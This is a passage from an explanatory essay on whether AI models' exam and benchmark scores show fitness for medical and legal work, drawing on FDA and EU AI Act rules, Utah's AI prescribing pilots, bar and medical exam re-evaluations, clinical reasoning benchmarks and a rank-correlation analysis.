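where n is the number of patients, TP is the number of patients with the disease whom the model flags, and FP is the number it flags who do not have the disease. The threshold p is the lowest probability of disease at which the doctor would act.

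Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a cancer and that the doctor would order a biopsy at a risk of 5% or more. At this threshold, the doctor considers one missed cancer as bad as 19 unnecessary biopsies. A model that flags 250 patients, 90 of whom have the cancer, has a net benefit of 0.090 − 0.160 × 1/19 = 0.082. Biopsying every patient would give 0.053 and biopsying none would give 0, so the doctor should use the model. This result depends on how common the cancer is in the clinic and how the doctor weighs the two kinds of error, neither of which a licensing exam measures.

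### Licences and intended uses

When a regulator has to approve a person or a product, the law determines how broad the approval is. American states license doctors who have passed the exams and completed supervised training to practise medicine in general, although each hospital decides which procedures a doctor may perform there. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead clears medical devices for an intended use.

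In US law, a product's intended use helps determine whether it is a medical device. The FDA looks for objective evidence of the company's intent, such as the product's labelling, advertising and design. An image-recognition program sold for sorting holiday photos is not a medical device, but it becomes one if the company advertises it for finding melanomas. The intended use also determines what the company has to prove, which naturally leads to narrow tests. For example, evidence that the program finds melanomas does not support a claim that it can assess eczema.

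Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) note in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* that the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools in this way, mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks. A program that reads one kind of scan suits the system because a company can measure its performance on a finite set of tasks. An LLM suits it less well because the same model can interpret laboratory results, suggest doses and advise patients on managing a disease. Bressman (2026) reports in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that the FDA had not authorised any generative AI model by April 2026. He attributes this partly to exemptions for some software that supports clinicians' decisions, and partly to companies' efforts to keep their products from counting as devices.

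The EU's AI Act of 2024 has rules at both levels. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers must document these models, and developers of the most powerful ones must also evaluate the models themselves and reduce any serious risks they find.

The Act also regulates AI systems, the products built with such models, according to their intended purpose. This is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, including the context and conditions of use. Some purposes make a system high-risk. The rules for high-risk systems, which take effect in stages, require the provider to test the system against predefined metrics and thresholds that suit its intended purpose.

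The same LLM can therefore fall under both sets of rules. A tool that helps judges research and interpret the law is on the Act's high-risk list, while one that helps a firm's lawyers find clauses in leases is not. A company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose takes on the legal duties of a provider, and it cannot rely on the original developer's broad testing of the model.

### Proposals to license clinical AI

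Bressman and colleagues propose licensing clinical AI much as states license practitioners. They argue that generative models are too versatile for rules designed for single-purpose devices. It is also unclear who is accountable for the result when one company builds a model, a second fine-tunes it and a third adds plug-ins.

Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, sets out how the licence would work:

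1. The model passes technical tests of defined competencies, a kind of national board exam for AI.
2. It goes through a supervised pilot, or "residency", in health systems with national accreditation for this role.
3. The licence lists the functions that the model may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy.
4. Each hospital's AI committee decides which of these functions to allow locally. It can withdraw permission if quality falls below its thresholds.
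5. The developer reruns updated benchmarks every year and reports on clinical performance. A licensing board can demand changes, or suspend or revoke the licence.

A doctor's licence covers medicine as a whole, but a licence of this kind would cover only named functions, such as interpreting images. Broad tests would help to decide which models could enter supervised practice, and hospitals would still check each function locally. Bressman does not want regulators to reuse human exams as the broad tests. He thinks passing a board-style exam is no longer a meaningful benchmark, because a model can do very well on test questions and still give fabricated, flattering or erratic answers in practice.

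Penn LDI reports that Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter support the proposal to license AI, particularly systems that set their own goals and carry out tasks without human supervision. Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial published alongside the proposal, are sympathetic but see several gaps. They think existing rules are adequate for many single-purpose tools. For generative models, someone would still have to assess before deployment the specific harms each model could cause, so some central regulation would probably remain. They also doubt whether bodies like the medical boards, which know how to judge people, could acquire the expertise to judge AI.

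The residency only partly addresses the worry about harm, because the patients in a supervised pilot are real. Rittenberg and colleagues call liability a thorny question. Bressman and colleagues answer that the supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for higher-risk functions or under a restricted licence, and that the developer would become liable as the model gained autonomy. This leaves cases in between open to dispute, such as a doctor who approves hundreds of the model's decisions a day. Annual retesting may also be too slow, since developers often replace a model within months.

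Some supporters of AI licensing do not want narrow licences. Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from an American think tank, would require a supermajority vote for any rule that restricts what a licensed AI may do, which would make it hard for regulators to narrow a licence after a bad result. AFT's *Healthcare workers warn*, from a union that represents nurses as well as teachers, reports objections from nurses and physicians who fear that the bill would let autonomous systems take over work that licensed clinicians now do.

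### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has already let AI systems do small parts of a practitioner's job, but only one at a time. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a rule for a company for up to 12 months, with possible extensions, while it gathers evidence on whether to change the rule. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* says that each agreement covers one company, one product and one defined set of tasks. The office began with prescription refills because the task is narrow and the safety question is easy to state.

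The first agreement was with Doctronic. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's system to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a drug or change a treatment. Patients prove their identity and photograph the old label or pill bottle. The system checks for a more recent prescription with Surescripts, an electronic prescribing network. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness, and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. The original list of permitted drugs had 192 entries, including blood pressure pills and antidepressants.

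Doctronic's application cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the system's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and the treatment plans agreed in 99.2%. But renewing a prescription is a different task, because the patient usually has an existing diagnosis rather than a new complaint, and the danger is more likely to be a new drug interaction or an overdue blood test. The pilot itself therefore had to serve as the test of refills. Under the agreement, a doctor would review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients soon after it did. After that, doctors would review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

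The state has since made the first stage stricter by requiring 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines, rather than 250 in total, before Doctronic can move that group to the second stage. The change makes sense because refilling prescriptions is one activity that covers a wide range of subject matter. Spread evenly over 192 drugs, 250 prescriptions come to little more than one each, so doctors could have completed the first stage without seeing any renewals for some drugs. Even if doctors reviewed 250 prescriptions in one group and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

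A later refill pilot with Legion Health is narrower from the start. The Utah Department of Commerce describes it as limited to maintenance psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants.

In autumn 2026, Utah went further and let a system from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the pilot will run until October 2027 and that the system can choose only from approved treatments. It cannot prescribe oral medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also excludes patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne.

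According to the office, two doctors must approve each prescription in the first stage of such a pilot, although ASCO AI in Oncology mentions only one. To move to the next stage, the company must show at least 95% agreement between the system and the doctors, and the system must have stopped in every case where it should have. The office does not list an exam score among its conditions for moving between stages. Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases, which is just above the threshold.

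The 95% rule gives regulators what they need for a deployment decision, a rate they can compare with a threshold. However, it measures agreement with doctors, who can be wrong. In the Doctronic study, experts reviewed the cases where the diagnoses differed and judged the system's performance superior to the clinician's in 36.1% of them. Agreement also does not show whether patients' skin improves.

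In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) rejected the request on the grounds that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. Bressman objects that companies define their own benchmarks, persuade regulators to accept them and study performance only after deployment. The state office replies that companies can propose benchmarks, but the office and the relevant licensing agency must approve them. Requiring approval is a real check, though a company that writes the first draft still has some influence over the standard it has to meet. Separate agreements also don't create the common national standard that Bressman wants.

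Nobody has settled whether the pilots are legal under federal law. Bressman argues that Doctronic's system is a device under the FDA's own guidance. Utah and the company maintain that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises the same question, because a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would allow AI systems to prescribe with state approval, but it was still in committee in April 2026.

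## The argument from passing the exam to being fit for the field

Utah's conditions for extending its AI prescribing pilots do not include an exam score, but many people would find one persuasive. States trust an exam to tell them who is ready to practise medicine or law, so a model that passes the same exam, perhaps with a higher mark than most candidates, seems ready for the same work. This argument depends on four premises:

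1. The score reflects knowledge of the field, and not just skill at answering exam questions.
2. A model that has the knowledge can apply it to a case.
3. The cases in the exam resemble the cases in practice.
4. An exam that screens people well also screens models well.

The argument works only if all four premises hold. Someone who is 80% sure of each and treats them as independent should be only about 41% sure that they all hold.

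### Knowledge or exam technique

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and announced that it had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states share. Half of its 400 points are for 200 multiple-choice questions, and half are for six essays and two exercises in which candidates work from supplied documents. GPT-4 scored 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half. The ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* put the total at 297, well above the 273 that Arizona, a strict state, required to pass.

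Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find out where the percentile came from. The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI's technical report gave no source for the figure. The researchers who had run the simulated exam mentioned only a chart from a recent sitting. Martínez found that a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois puts GPT-4's score near the 90th percentile. But most people who sit the exam in February failed it in July, and repeat candidates score much lower than first-timers. Martínez therefore compared the same score with other groups.

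| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written work |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

The drop in the last row comes from leaving out the people who failed. Suppose 27 of every 100 first-time candidates fail. A score that beats 62 of the 100 beats all 27 who failed and 35 of the 73 who passed, or 48% of those who passed.

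The original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. The dispute is mainly about which test-takers GPT-4 should be compared with, since it passes according to both sides. Martínez also reproduced the multiple-choice score of 158 but not the essay score, and questioned how the original team had marked the essays.

The gap between the two halves of the exam matters more for the premise about knowledge. GPT-4 scored higher than 69% of newly qualified lawyers on the multiple-choice questions but only 15% on the written work. The answer options may have helped it. It may also write poorly, since it did badly on other exams that involve writing, such as one in English literature. The bar results alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

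The newest models score well above GPT-4's successor on LegalBench and would very probably do better on the bar exam too. The choice of comparison group matters less as scores rise, because a model that outscored every candidate would rank first in any group. But a higher multiple-choice score would still not show how much the answer options had helped the model.

One way to find out is to change the form of a question and keep its content. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) does this with exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory specialists. There was reason to suspect the format, because models in earlier research had often beaten chance when they saw only the answer options. The exams contain 38,431 five-option questions, and 68% of them suited one of four changes. The scores below are for Qwen3.5-122B, the strongest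 of the 21 models tested. For the first three changes, they come from the final exam for Polish medical graduates.

- Multiple statements: the original question lists numbered statements and offers combinations of them, such as "1 and 3" or "2, 3 and 4". In the new version, the model has to list all the true statements itself. Its score fell from 84.0% to 62.8%.
- Multiple answers: the original has an option such as "answers C and D are correct". The new version removes this option, and the model has to select both C and D. Its score fell from 82.5% to 55.3%.
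- Substituted answer: "None of the answers is correct" replaces the right option. The model's score fell from 88.3% to 52.8%.
- Open-ended: the options disappear, and an LLM judge marks the model's own answer. The model averaged 63.1% across all the exams.

Across the first three changes, the model lost an average of about 28 points on the English versions of the exams and 31 on the Polish ones.

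The loss of lucky guesses explains only a small part of this drop. A model that knows 80% of the answers and guesses the rest among five options will score 84%. Without the guesses it would lose 4 points, but Qwen3.5-122B lost 21 on the multiple-statement questions. Another likely cause is that models can no longer eliminate options. A candidate who knows only that statement 2 is false can cross out every combination that includes it, whereas the new version requires a correct judgment on every statement.

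People use elimination too, and an exam that rewards it can still be a good exam. Lasik and colleagues did not give the altered questions to human candidates, so nobody knows how far people's scores would have dropped. The original exam's 56% pass mark would be unfair on the harder version.

A model can also score well on the altered questions for reasons unrelated to medicine. In the substituted-answer set, "None of the answers is correct" is always the right answer. MediPhi-Instruct, a small medical model, rose from 33.5% to 61.0% on the Polish version of the graduates' exam because it tended to choose that option whatever the question. It did not have this tendency on the English version, and its score there fell from 63.5% to 20.1%.

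The study suggests that an exam score overstates what a model knows, by an amount that varies between models. It did not include the leading commercial models, whose scores may drop less. But 63% on open-ended questions for specialists and new graduates is far more than a model could get by guessing, so most of a high exam score probably reflects knowledge. The 63% figure is inexact because the LLM judge agreed only moderately well with medical experts.

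### From knowing a rule to applying it

Even a model with excellent knowledge might fail to use it. For example, a model may be able to recite a guideline that recommends a certain calculation for patients with fatty liver disease, yet not do the calculation when it is given such a patient's blood results.

In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed Med Evidence Bench to test recall and use separately. Doctors in China wrote its 1,536 items at three levels, and the team tested ten models on them.

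| Level | Items | What the model receives | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | 319 | A multiple-choice question about a named guideline | 0.975–0.997 |
| Standardised scenario | 852 | A short case, a clear question and only the facts needed to answer it | 0.292–0.658 |
| Real-world scenario | 365 | A patient's full laboratory report, with little background and no stated problem | 0.182–0.447 |

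One of the real-world items concerns the risk of liver scarring in a patient with fatty liver disease. Doctors can estimate this risk with the FIB-4 index, which combines the patient's age, two liver enzymes (AST and ALT) and the platelet count:

FIB-4 = (age × AST) / (platelets × √ALT)

A hypothetical 58-year-old patient with an AST of 60, an ALT of 49 and a platelet count of 150 has a FIB-4 index of (58 × 60) / (150 × √49), or about 3.3. This is above 2.67, a common threshold for high risk of advanced liver fibrosis. A guideline question would ask for the index or the threshold by name, but a laboratory report lists the relevant values among dozens of other results, and the model has to combine them without being told to.

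Zhao and colleagues also broke down the scores on the laboratory reports by stage of reasoning. The models were better at noticing abnormal results than at using them. On average, they earned 77% of the points for picking out the relevant findings, 39% for calculations such as this one, 37% for applying the right rule to the patient and 16% for recommending what to do next.

The fall from 0.98 to 0.3 exaggerates the problem, however. The first level is multiple choice, while the others use rubrics, and an answer with a safety-critical error earns no points. The models earned only 16.5% of the points for matching findings to evidence, but those points required them to name a source, usually a Chinese guideline, and the prompt did not ask for sources. A model could therefore lose them even if its conclusion was right. Length also affected the results. When the researchers asked two of the models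 for more detail, scores rose by about 0.058 for every 1,000 extra characters. No doctors took the test, and a busy specialist who gave a short, sensible answer might also have scored badly.

The comparison between models is less open to these objections. The ten models differed by at most seven questions out of 319 on guideline knowledge, but they differed widely on the other levels. Their ranking also changed between levels. OpenEvidence, a medical system, was seventh on the standardised scenarios and first on the laboratory reports, though the researchers had to test it through its website, under different conditions from the others. Qwen3.8-Max fell from third to ninth. A hospital that looked only at the knowledge scores could not have told which of these models would make better use of a laboratory report.

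The best evidence on the other side comes from Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, published in *Science*. They mainly tested o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, and compared it with hundreds of doctors, many of whom had worked on the same cases in earlier studies. Several of the experiments required the model to use its knowledge:

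- In five cases about how to manage a patient, marked with rubrics from 25 experts, the model's median score was 89%. Doctors with their usual reference materials scored 34%, and GPT-4 scored 42%.
- In 20 teaching cases, each in four stages, the model got full marks for explaining its reasoning in 78 of 80 responses. Senior doctors did so in 28 of 80.
- In 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one 78.3% of the time. In 136 of these cases the researchers also asked which test to order next, and its choice was correct in 87.5%.

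The results were less impressive in other experiments. On six unpublished diagnostic cases, the model scored 97% and the doctors 74%, but with so few cases the difference could have been due to chance. In the teaching cases, the model was not significantly better than doctors at listing the diagnoses that would be most dangerous to miss.

The management cases still show that a model can apply medical knowledge very well when somebody has described the patient and asked a clear question. But they also show that the premise holds for only some models that pass the exam, so an exam score is poor evidence of this ability. GPT-4 also did well on licensing exams, but it scored less than half as much as o1-preview on the management cases.

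### Exam cases and real cases

The writer of an exam question decides which facts the candidate will see. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran, et al., 2026) gives the example of a 41-year-old woman who tells an online triage tool that she has had a headache since the day before. She does not mention that the pain peaked within seconds while she was lifting a suitcase. Such a sudden onset suggests bleeding around the brain, and an exam question would almost certainly include it. The tool never asks how the headache began and recommends routine follow-up.

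Exam questions also tend to ask for the final diagnosis or the best next step. But early in a consultation, a doctor has to keep in mind a list of possible diseases, called a differential diagnosis. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 written cases. The models were consistently weakest at differential diagnosis and did better at final diagnosis and management.

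In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) ran an early test on real cases, using the hospital records of 2,400 people who had come to an emergency department with abdominal pain caused by one of four diseases, including appendicitis and pancreatitis. The data-use rules barred them from sending the records to OpenAI or Google, so they tested versions of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model. Some of these versions had matched or beaten ChatGPT on licensing questions.

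Even when the models received all the relevant information at once, they were 16 to 25 percentage points less accurate than four hospital doctors on a sample of 80 patients. In the main experiment, the models received only the patient's account of the illness and had to request examinations, blood tests and scans themselves. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy fell from 58.8% with all the information provided to 45.5%, and two other models lost 11 and 13 percentage points. The models often diagnosed patients without requesting a test that the guidelines required.

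These models are several generations old, so their scores are not a guide to how current models perform. But both conditions used the same diseases and models, so the drop still shows how much harder the task became when the models had to collect the facts.

Newer models are much better at diagnosis, but they often still leave out parts of the work. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KlinikeBench*, had clinicians write 333 cases, each with a virtual patient played by an LLM. The model under test has up to 32 turns to question the patient, look up records, order tests and record a diagnosis. It completes a case only if it meets four criteria:

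1. The final diagnosis is right.
2. The model has used every tool that the clinician listed as required, such as a particular scan or blood test.
3. Its orders meet any conditions on the details, such as which part of the body to scan.
4. It has asked about every topic on the clinician's must-ask list. Topics that the patient brings up without a question do not count.

The best of the 31 models, Claude Opus 5, diagnosed 90.7% of the cases correctly but completed only 29.4%. The table compares it with two OpenAI models.

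| Measure | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 90.7% | 80.2% | 84.4% |
| Cases with all required tools used | 44.1% | 53.2% | 8.7% |
| Must-ask topics covered, on average | 89.9% | 73.5% | 78.3% |
| Cases completed | 29.4% | 23.4% | 3.6% |

The models mostly failed on the required tools. On average, the 31 models used every required tool in 27.9% of cases, although they got the diagnosis right in 73.6%. Missed questions also matter more than they appear to in the table, because a typical case has four must-ask topics and a model that misses one fails the case, much as a model that misses one requirement in Legal Research Bench doesn't get full marks.

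These failures may not all matter in a clinic. A model that makes the right diagnosis without a required test may have guessed, or the clinician who wrote the case may have required a test that wasn't necessary. The scoring program also checks only whether the model called the required tool by name. If the required tools include one for looking up the patient's medicines, a model that gets the same information by asking the patient still fails.

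The limit on turns also had some effect. In a follow-up on 50 cases, Grok 4.7 completed 22% with the usual limit and 50% with a limit of 45 steps, mainly because it used more of the required tools. With no limit, it completed only 30%, and the changes for four other models were small enough to be due to chance. Fang and colleagues give no score for human clinicians, who might also skip some of the required steps. KlinikeBench therefore shows that a model can reach a correct diagnosis with an incomplete assessment, but not that the models are worse than doctors.

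Brodeur and colleagues did make that comparison, using real patients. They chose 76 cases at random from the emergency department of a large teaching hospital in Boston and gave the records to two senior doctors and to o1, the full version of o1-preview. For three points in each patient's stay, the model and the doctors listed the most likely diagnoses from what the record contained by then. Two other doctors scored the lists without knowing who had written them, and could rarely tell. The table shows how often each list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

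| Who made the list | On arrival | After seeing the emergency doctor | On admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 67.1% | 72.4% | 81.6% |
| First doctor | 55.3% | 61.8% | 78.9% |
| Second doctor | 50.0% | 52.6% | 69.7% |

When patients arrived and their records contained the least information, o1 was right about 51 of them and the better of the two doctors was right about 42. By admission, the difference had shrunk to two patients. Nobody had tidied up the records for the study. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, said in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". The model is from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better.

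This is a serious answer to the view that models can only handle exam cases, but how far it supports the premise depends on what counts as a case. Sivanathan and colleagues, some of whom work at the AI company Atman Labs, point out that clinicians had written even the short notes from the patient's arrival. Someone had already questioned the patient, chosen what to record and put it in medical language. A nurse would have seen the woman with the headache and might well have asked how quickly it came on.

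The doctors in the study also had to judge patients from text, without seeing or examining them as they normally would. Brodeur and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept. They note that emergency staff often have to decide how urgent a case is and where to send the patient, and that these decisions may not depend on identifying the disease. The 2024 preprint was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, a stronger claim than the title of the version in *Science*.

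Outside experts were impressed but made similar points. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield noted that the patients came from a single elite hospital. The study also did not examine whether the model made more errors for some groups, such as elderly patients or non-English speakers. Ewen Harrison, a professor of surgery in Edinburgh, thought such systems were starting to look useful for second opinions, but added that a good list of diagnoses is not the same as better care.

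Some differences between exam cases and real ones are easier to remove than others. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2026) distinguishes assumptions about the task from assumptions about the outcome. Test designers can address many of the task assumptions themselves, for example by using patients' own written descriptions or by making the model hold a conversation. The assumption that patients and staff will act on a correct answer is about the outcome, and researchers can test it only by studying those people.

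The premise is therefore reasonable for a model that gives second opinions on written records in a hospital like the one in Boston, but much weaker for a model that has to take the patient's history itself.

### Screening people and screening models

The last premise relies on the exam's record with people, which in medicine is fairly good. Norcini and colleagues (2014) studied doctors in Pennsylvania who had trained abroad. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, they found that patients whose doctors had scored about 20 points higher on the USMLE had about a 4% lower risk of dying in hospital. The study could include only doctors who had passed, so it does not show how people who failed would have performed.

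The case for the bar exam is less clear, because Martínez doubts that it measures competence well even in human lawyers. It tests general legal principles rather than the law of any particular state, and answering multiple-choice questions is not part of a lawyer's work. If the exam is a poor screen for people, there is little reason to use it for models.

An exam that screens people well can do so without testing everything the job requires, because the candidates already have much in common. They can read a number off a page, and they know when they have not understood something. Medical students also spend years with patients, and new doctors work under supervision before they practise alone. Examiners have little reason to test what every candidate can do, since a question that everyone gets right does not help them decide who should pass.

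A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let K be the knowledge that the exam tests and B everything else that the job requires. The probability that someone who passes is fit for the job is

P(fit | pass) = P(K | pass) × P(B | K and pass)

Suppose that 95% of the people who pass the exam have the knowledge it tests, and that 95% of those also have everything else the job requires. Then about 90% of the people who pass are fit to practise. Of the models that pass, 95% might also have the knowledge, but if only half of those have everything else, only about 48% of the models that pass are fit. Passing the exam is evidence of the knowledge. People who have the knowledge usually have the rest because of their upbringing and professional training, which models have not had.

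Hager and colleagues showed three models laboratory results with the normal range beside each one, and asked whether the result was below, within or above the range. The best model classified 70% of the low results and 77% of the high ones correctly. WizardLM got only 24% of the high results right, when random guessing would have given about 33%. No licensing exam would include such a question, because anyone who can read numbers should get it right.

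Current models seldom make this kind of mistake. In Med Evidence Bench, the ten models rarely altered a reported value or misused a threshold. Other weaknesses persist that can be just as hard to see in an exam score. Fang and colleagues compared how well models diagnosed the KlinikeBench cases from a written summary with how well they did in conversation with the virtual patient. GPT-5.4 got about 67% right from the summary and DeepSeek-v4-pro 64%, but in conversation GPT-5.4 rose to 80% and DeepSeek-v4-pro fell to 29%.

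Two medical graduates with such similar written results would be unlikely to differ so much with a patient. Part of the gap between the models may come more from operating the software than from medicine, since they had to work through a command-line program. A hospital choosing between them would still need to know about the gap.

Examiners can also largely assume that people know when to withhold judgement. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a study of 1,000 simulated consultations about headaches, in which models said they could not yet decide in 5.2% of cases when they had complete information and in only 13.8% when they had a fifth of it. They also cite research in which models given an invented test result or disease built it into their reasoning in 50% to 82% of cases. Doctors make mistakes like these too, and neither result comes with a human score for comparison. But a multiple-choice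 exam can hardly detect the problem, because the candidate has to choose an answer and the facts in the question are true.

Comparing models with people can also overrate the models. The bar exam is closed-book, so a candidate who recalls an obscure rule has probably studied a lot of law and thought about how it fits together. Martínez points out that a model in effect takes the exam open-book, because it has learned from an enormous amount of text. A correct answer is therefore weaker evidence of understanding when it comes from a model.

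A defender of the argument could reply that nobody relies on the exam alone for people either, so a model could pass the exam and then work under supervision, as Bressman and colleagues propose. A defender could also compare the model with professionals on the work itself, as Brodeur and colleagues did with the emergency cases. Both replies are sound, but the exam is not enough, because the evidence that the model is fit would come from the supervised work or the direct comparison.

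Like other broad tests, the exam is more useful for ruling models out. A model that cannot answer clearly posed multiple-choice questions is unlikely to handle a real patient or client well. Even then, the evaluator should check why the model failed. The instructions in an earlier version of Lasik and colleagues' benchmark included a sample answer, and some models tended to repeat its letter. When the researchers simplified the instructions and, where possible, restricted the output to valid answers, the average score of Meditron3-70B, a medical model, rose from 17% to 56%.

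## Whether a broad score predicts performance on one task

A very low exam score is a good reason to drop a model, but evaluators often also hope that the model with the best score on a broad test will be the best, or nearly the best, at a specific job. To check this, researchers have to give the same models both the broad test and a test of that job. They can then calculate how closely the two rankings agree and see how the top model on the broad test did at the job.

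### Genetics questions and contact reports

Harris and colleagues ran the same 11 open-weight models on all 16 tasks in the public health suite, so their results allow such a check. The exam-style tasks are 93 questions on medical genetics and 276 on nutrition, both from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. The table compares the models' genetics scores with their scores for sorting reports of contact with an infected person. Models with equal scores share a rank, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

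| Model | Genetics | Contact reports | Genetics rank | Contact rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.91 | 0.48 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.91 | 0.49 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.90 | 0.42 | 3.5 | 5 | 2.25 |
| Mistral Large | 0.90 | 0.22 | 3.5 | 11 | 56.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.86 | 0.53 | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| Command R | 0.78 | 0.36 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 | 0.26 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
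| Llama 3 8B | 0.70 | 0.23 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Stable Beluga 2 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 9 | 4 | 25 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.59 | 0.24 | 10.5 | 9 | 2.25 |
| Flan-T5 XXL | 0.59 | 0.28 | 10.5 | 7 | 12.25 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if both tests put the models in the same order, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. For n models, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

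The squared differences add up to 121.5, so ρ = 1 − 729/1,320 = 0.45, or 0.44 with a small correction for ties. Mistral Large contributes nearly half of that total. The correlation among the other ten models is 0.68.

One argument for leaving out Mistral Large is that Harris and colleagues, who had limited computing power, ran it in a compressed form that stores each parameter less precisely. They suggest that this may explain its poor results. However, the same compression did little harm to three Llama models, whose contact scores changed by −4.3, +0.8 and −1.6 percentage points. The compressed Mistral Large also equalled the best score, 0.94, for spotting food poisoning in restaurant reviews. Another possible cause is that the contact reports often mention sexual activity, which developers train many models to avoid. The published scores are not enough to establish the cause.

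Whether to include the model depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Someone studying how knowledge of genetics relates to sorting reports might reasonably exclude a model that may have been damaged by compression. But an agency that could only afford to run the compressed version would have seen it score 0.90 on the exam and then 0.22 on sorting reports, whatever the cause.

Eleven models are too few to measure the correlation precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.8 with Mistral Large and from about 0.1 to 0.9 without it. Six of the models also belong to the Llama family, so their results are not independent.

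The best model at sorting contact reports, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked only fifth in genetics. If the agency had chosen either of the top two genetics models instead, it would have scored 4 or 5 percentage points lower on sorting. The next two models in genetics, Gemma 2 and Mistral Large, would have scored 11 and 31 points lower. A rule that excluded every model below 0.75 in genetics would have removed four of the five weakest remaining models, but also Stable Beluga 2, which ranked fourth at sorting reports.

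The same exam predicts some tasks much better than others. These are its rank correlations with five of the other tasks, calculated from the published scores of all 11 models:

| Task | Rank correlation with genetics |
|---|---|
| Nutrition questions | 0.91 |
| Working out the country from a "place of birth" answer | 0.88 |
| Spotting food poisoning in restaurant reviews | 0.51 |
| Sorting contact reports | 0.44 |
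| Spotting bird flu in news headlines | 0.07 |

The correlation for place of birth is probably high because the task requires recall. A model has to know which country a town is in, much as it has to know which gene causes a disease. For the contact reports, the prompt contains the rules and the model has to apply them.

The correlation for headlines is low for a different reason. Ten of the 11 models scored between 0.90 and 0.97, so their order depends on small differences that may be due to chance. The other model, Flan-T5, scored 0.44, largely because it often failed to produce the required output format. A low correlation is not a big concern when nearly every model does the task well, because the choice of model then makes little difference.

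Rankings on a task can also change with the prompt. When Harris and colleagues added ten worked examples to the contact task, most models gained more than 10 percentage points. Llama 3 8B, which had been behind Mistral 7B and Flan-T5, overtook both.

### The case for a common factor

All five of these correlations are positive, and researchers have found the same pattern among general benchmarks. More than a century ago, psychologists noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and they developed factor analysis to study this pattern. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains how to apply the method to LLMs, with models in place of people and tasks in place of test items. Factor analysis separates the variation that tasks share from the variation specific to each one.

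With a single common factor, model i's standardised score on test j is

zᵢⱼ = λⱼgᵢ + uᵢⱼ

Here gᵢ is the model's general ability, λⱼ (the loading) is how strongly the test reflects that ability, and uᵢⱼ is everything specific to that model on that test, including luck. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

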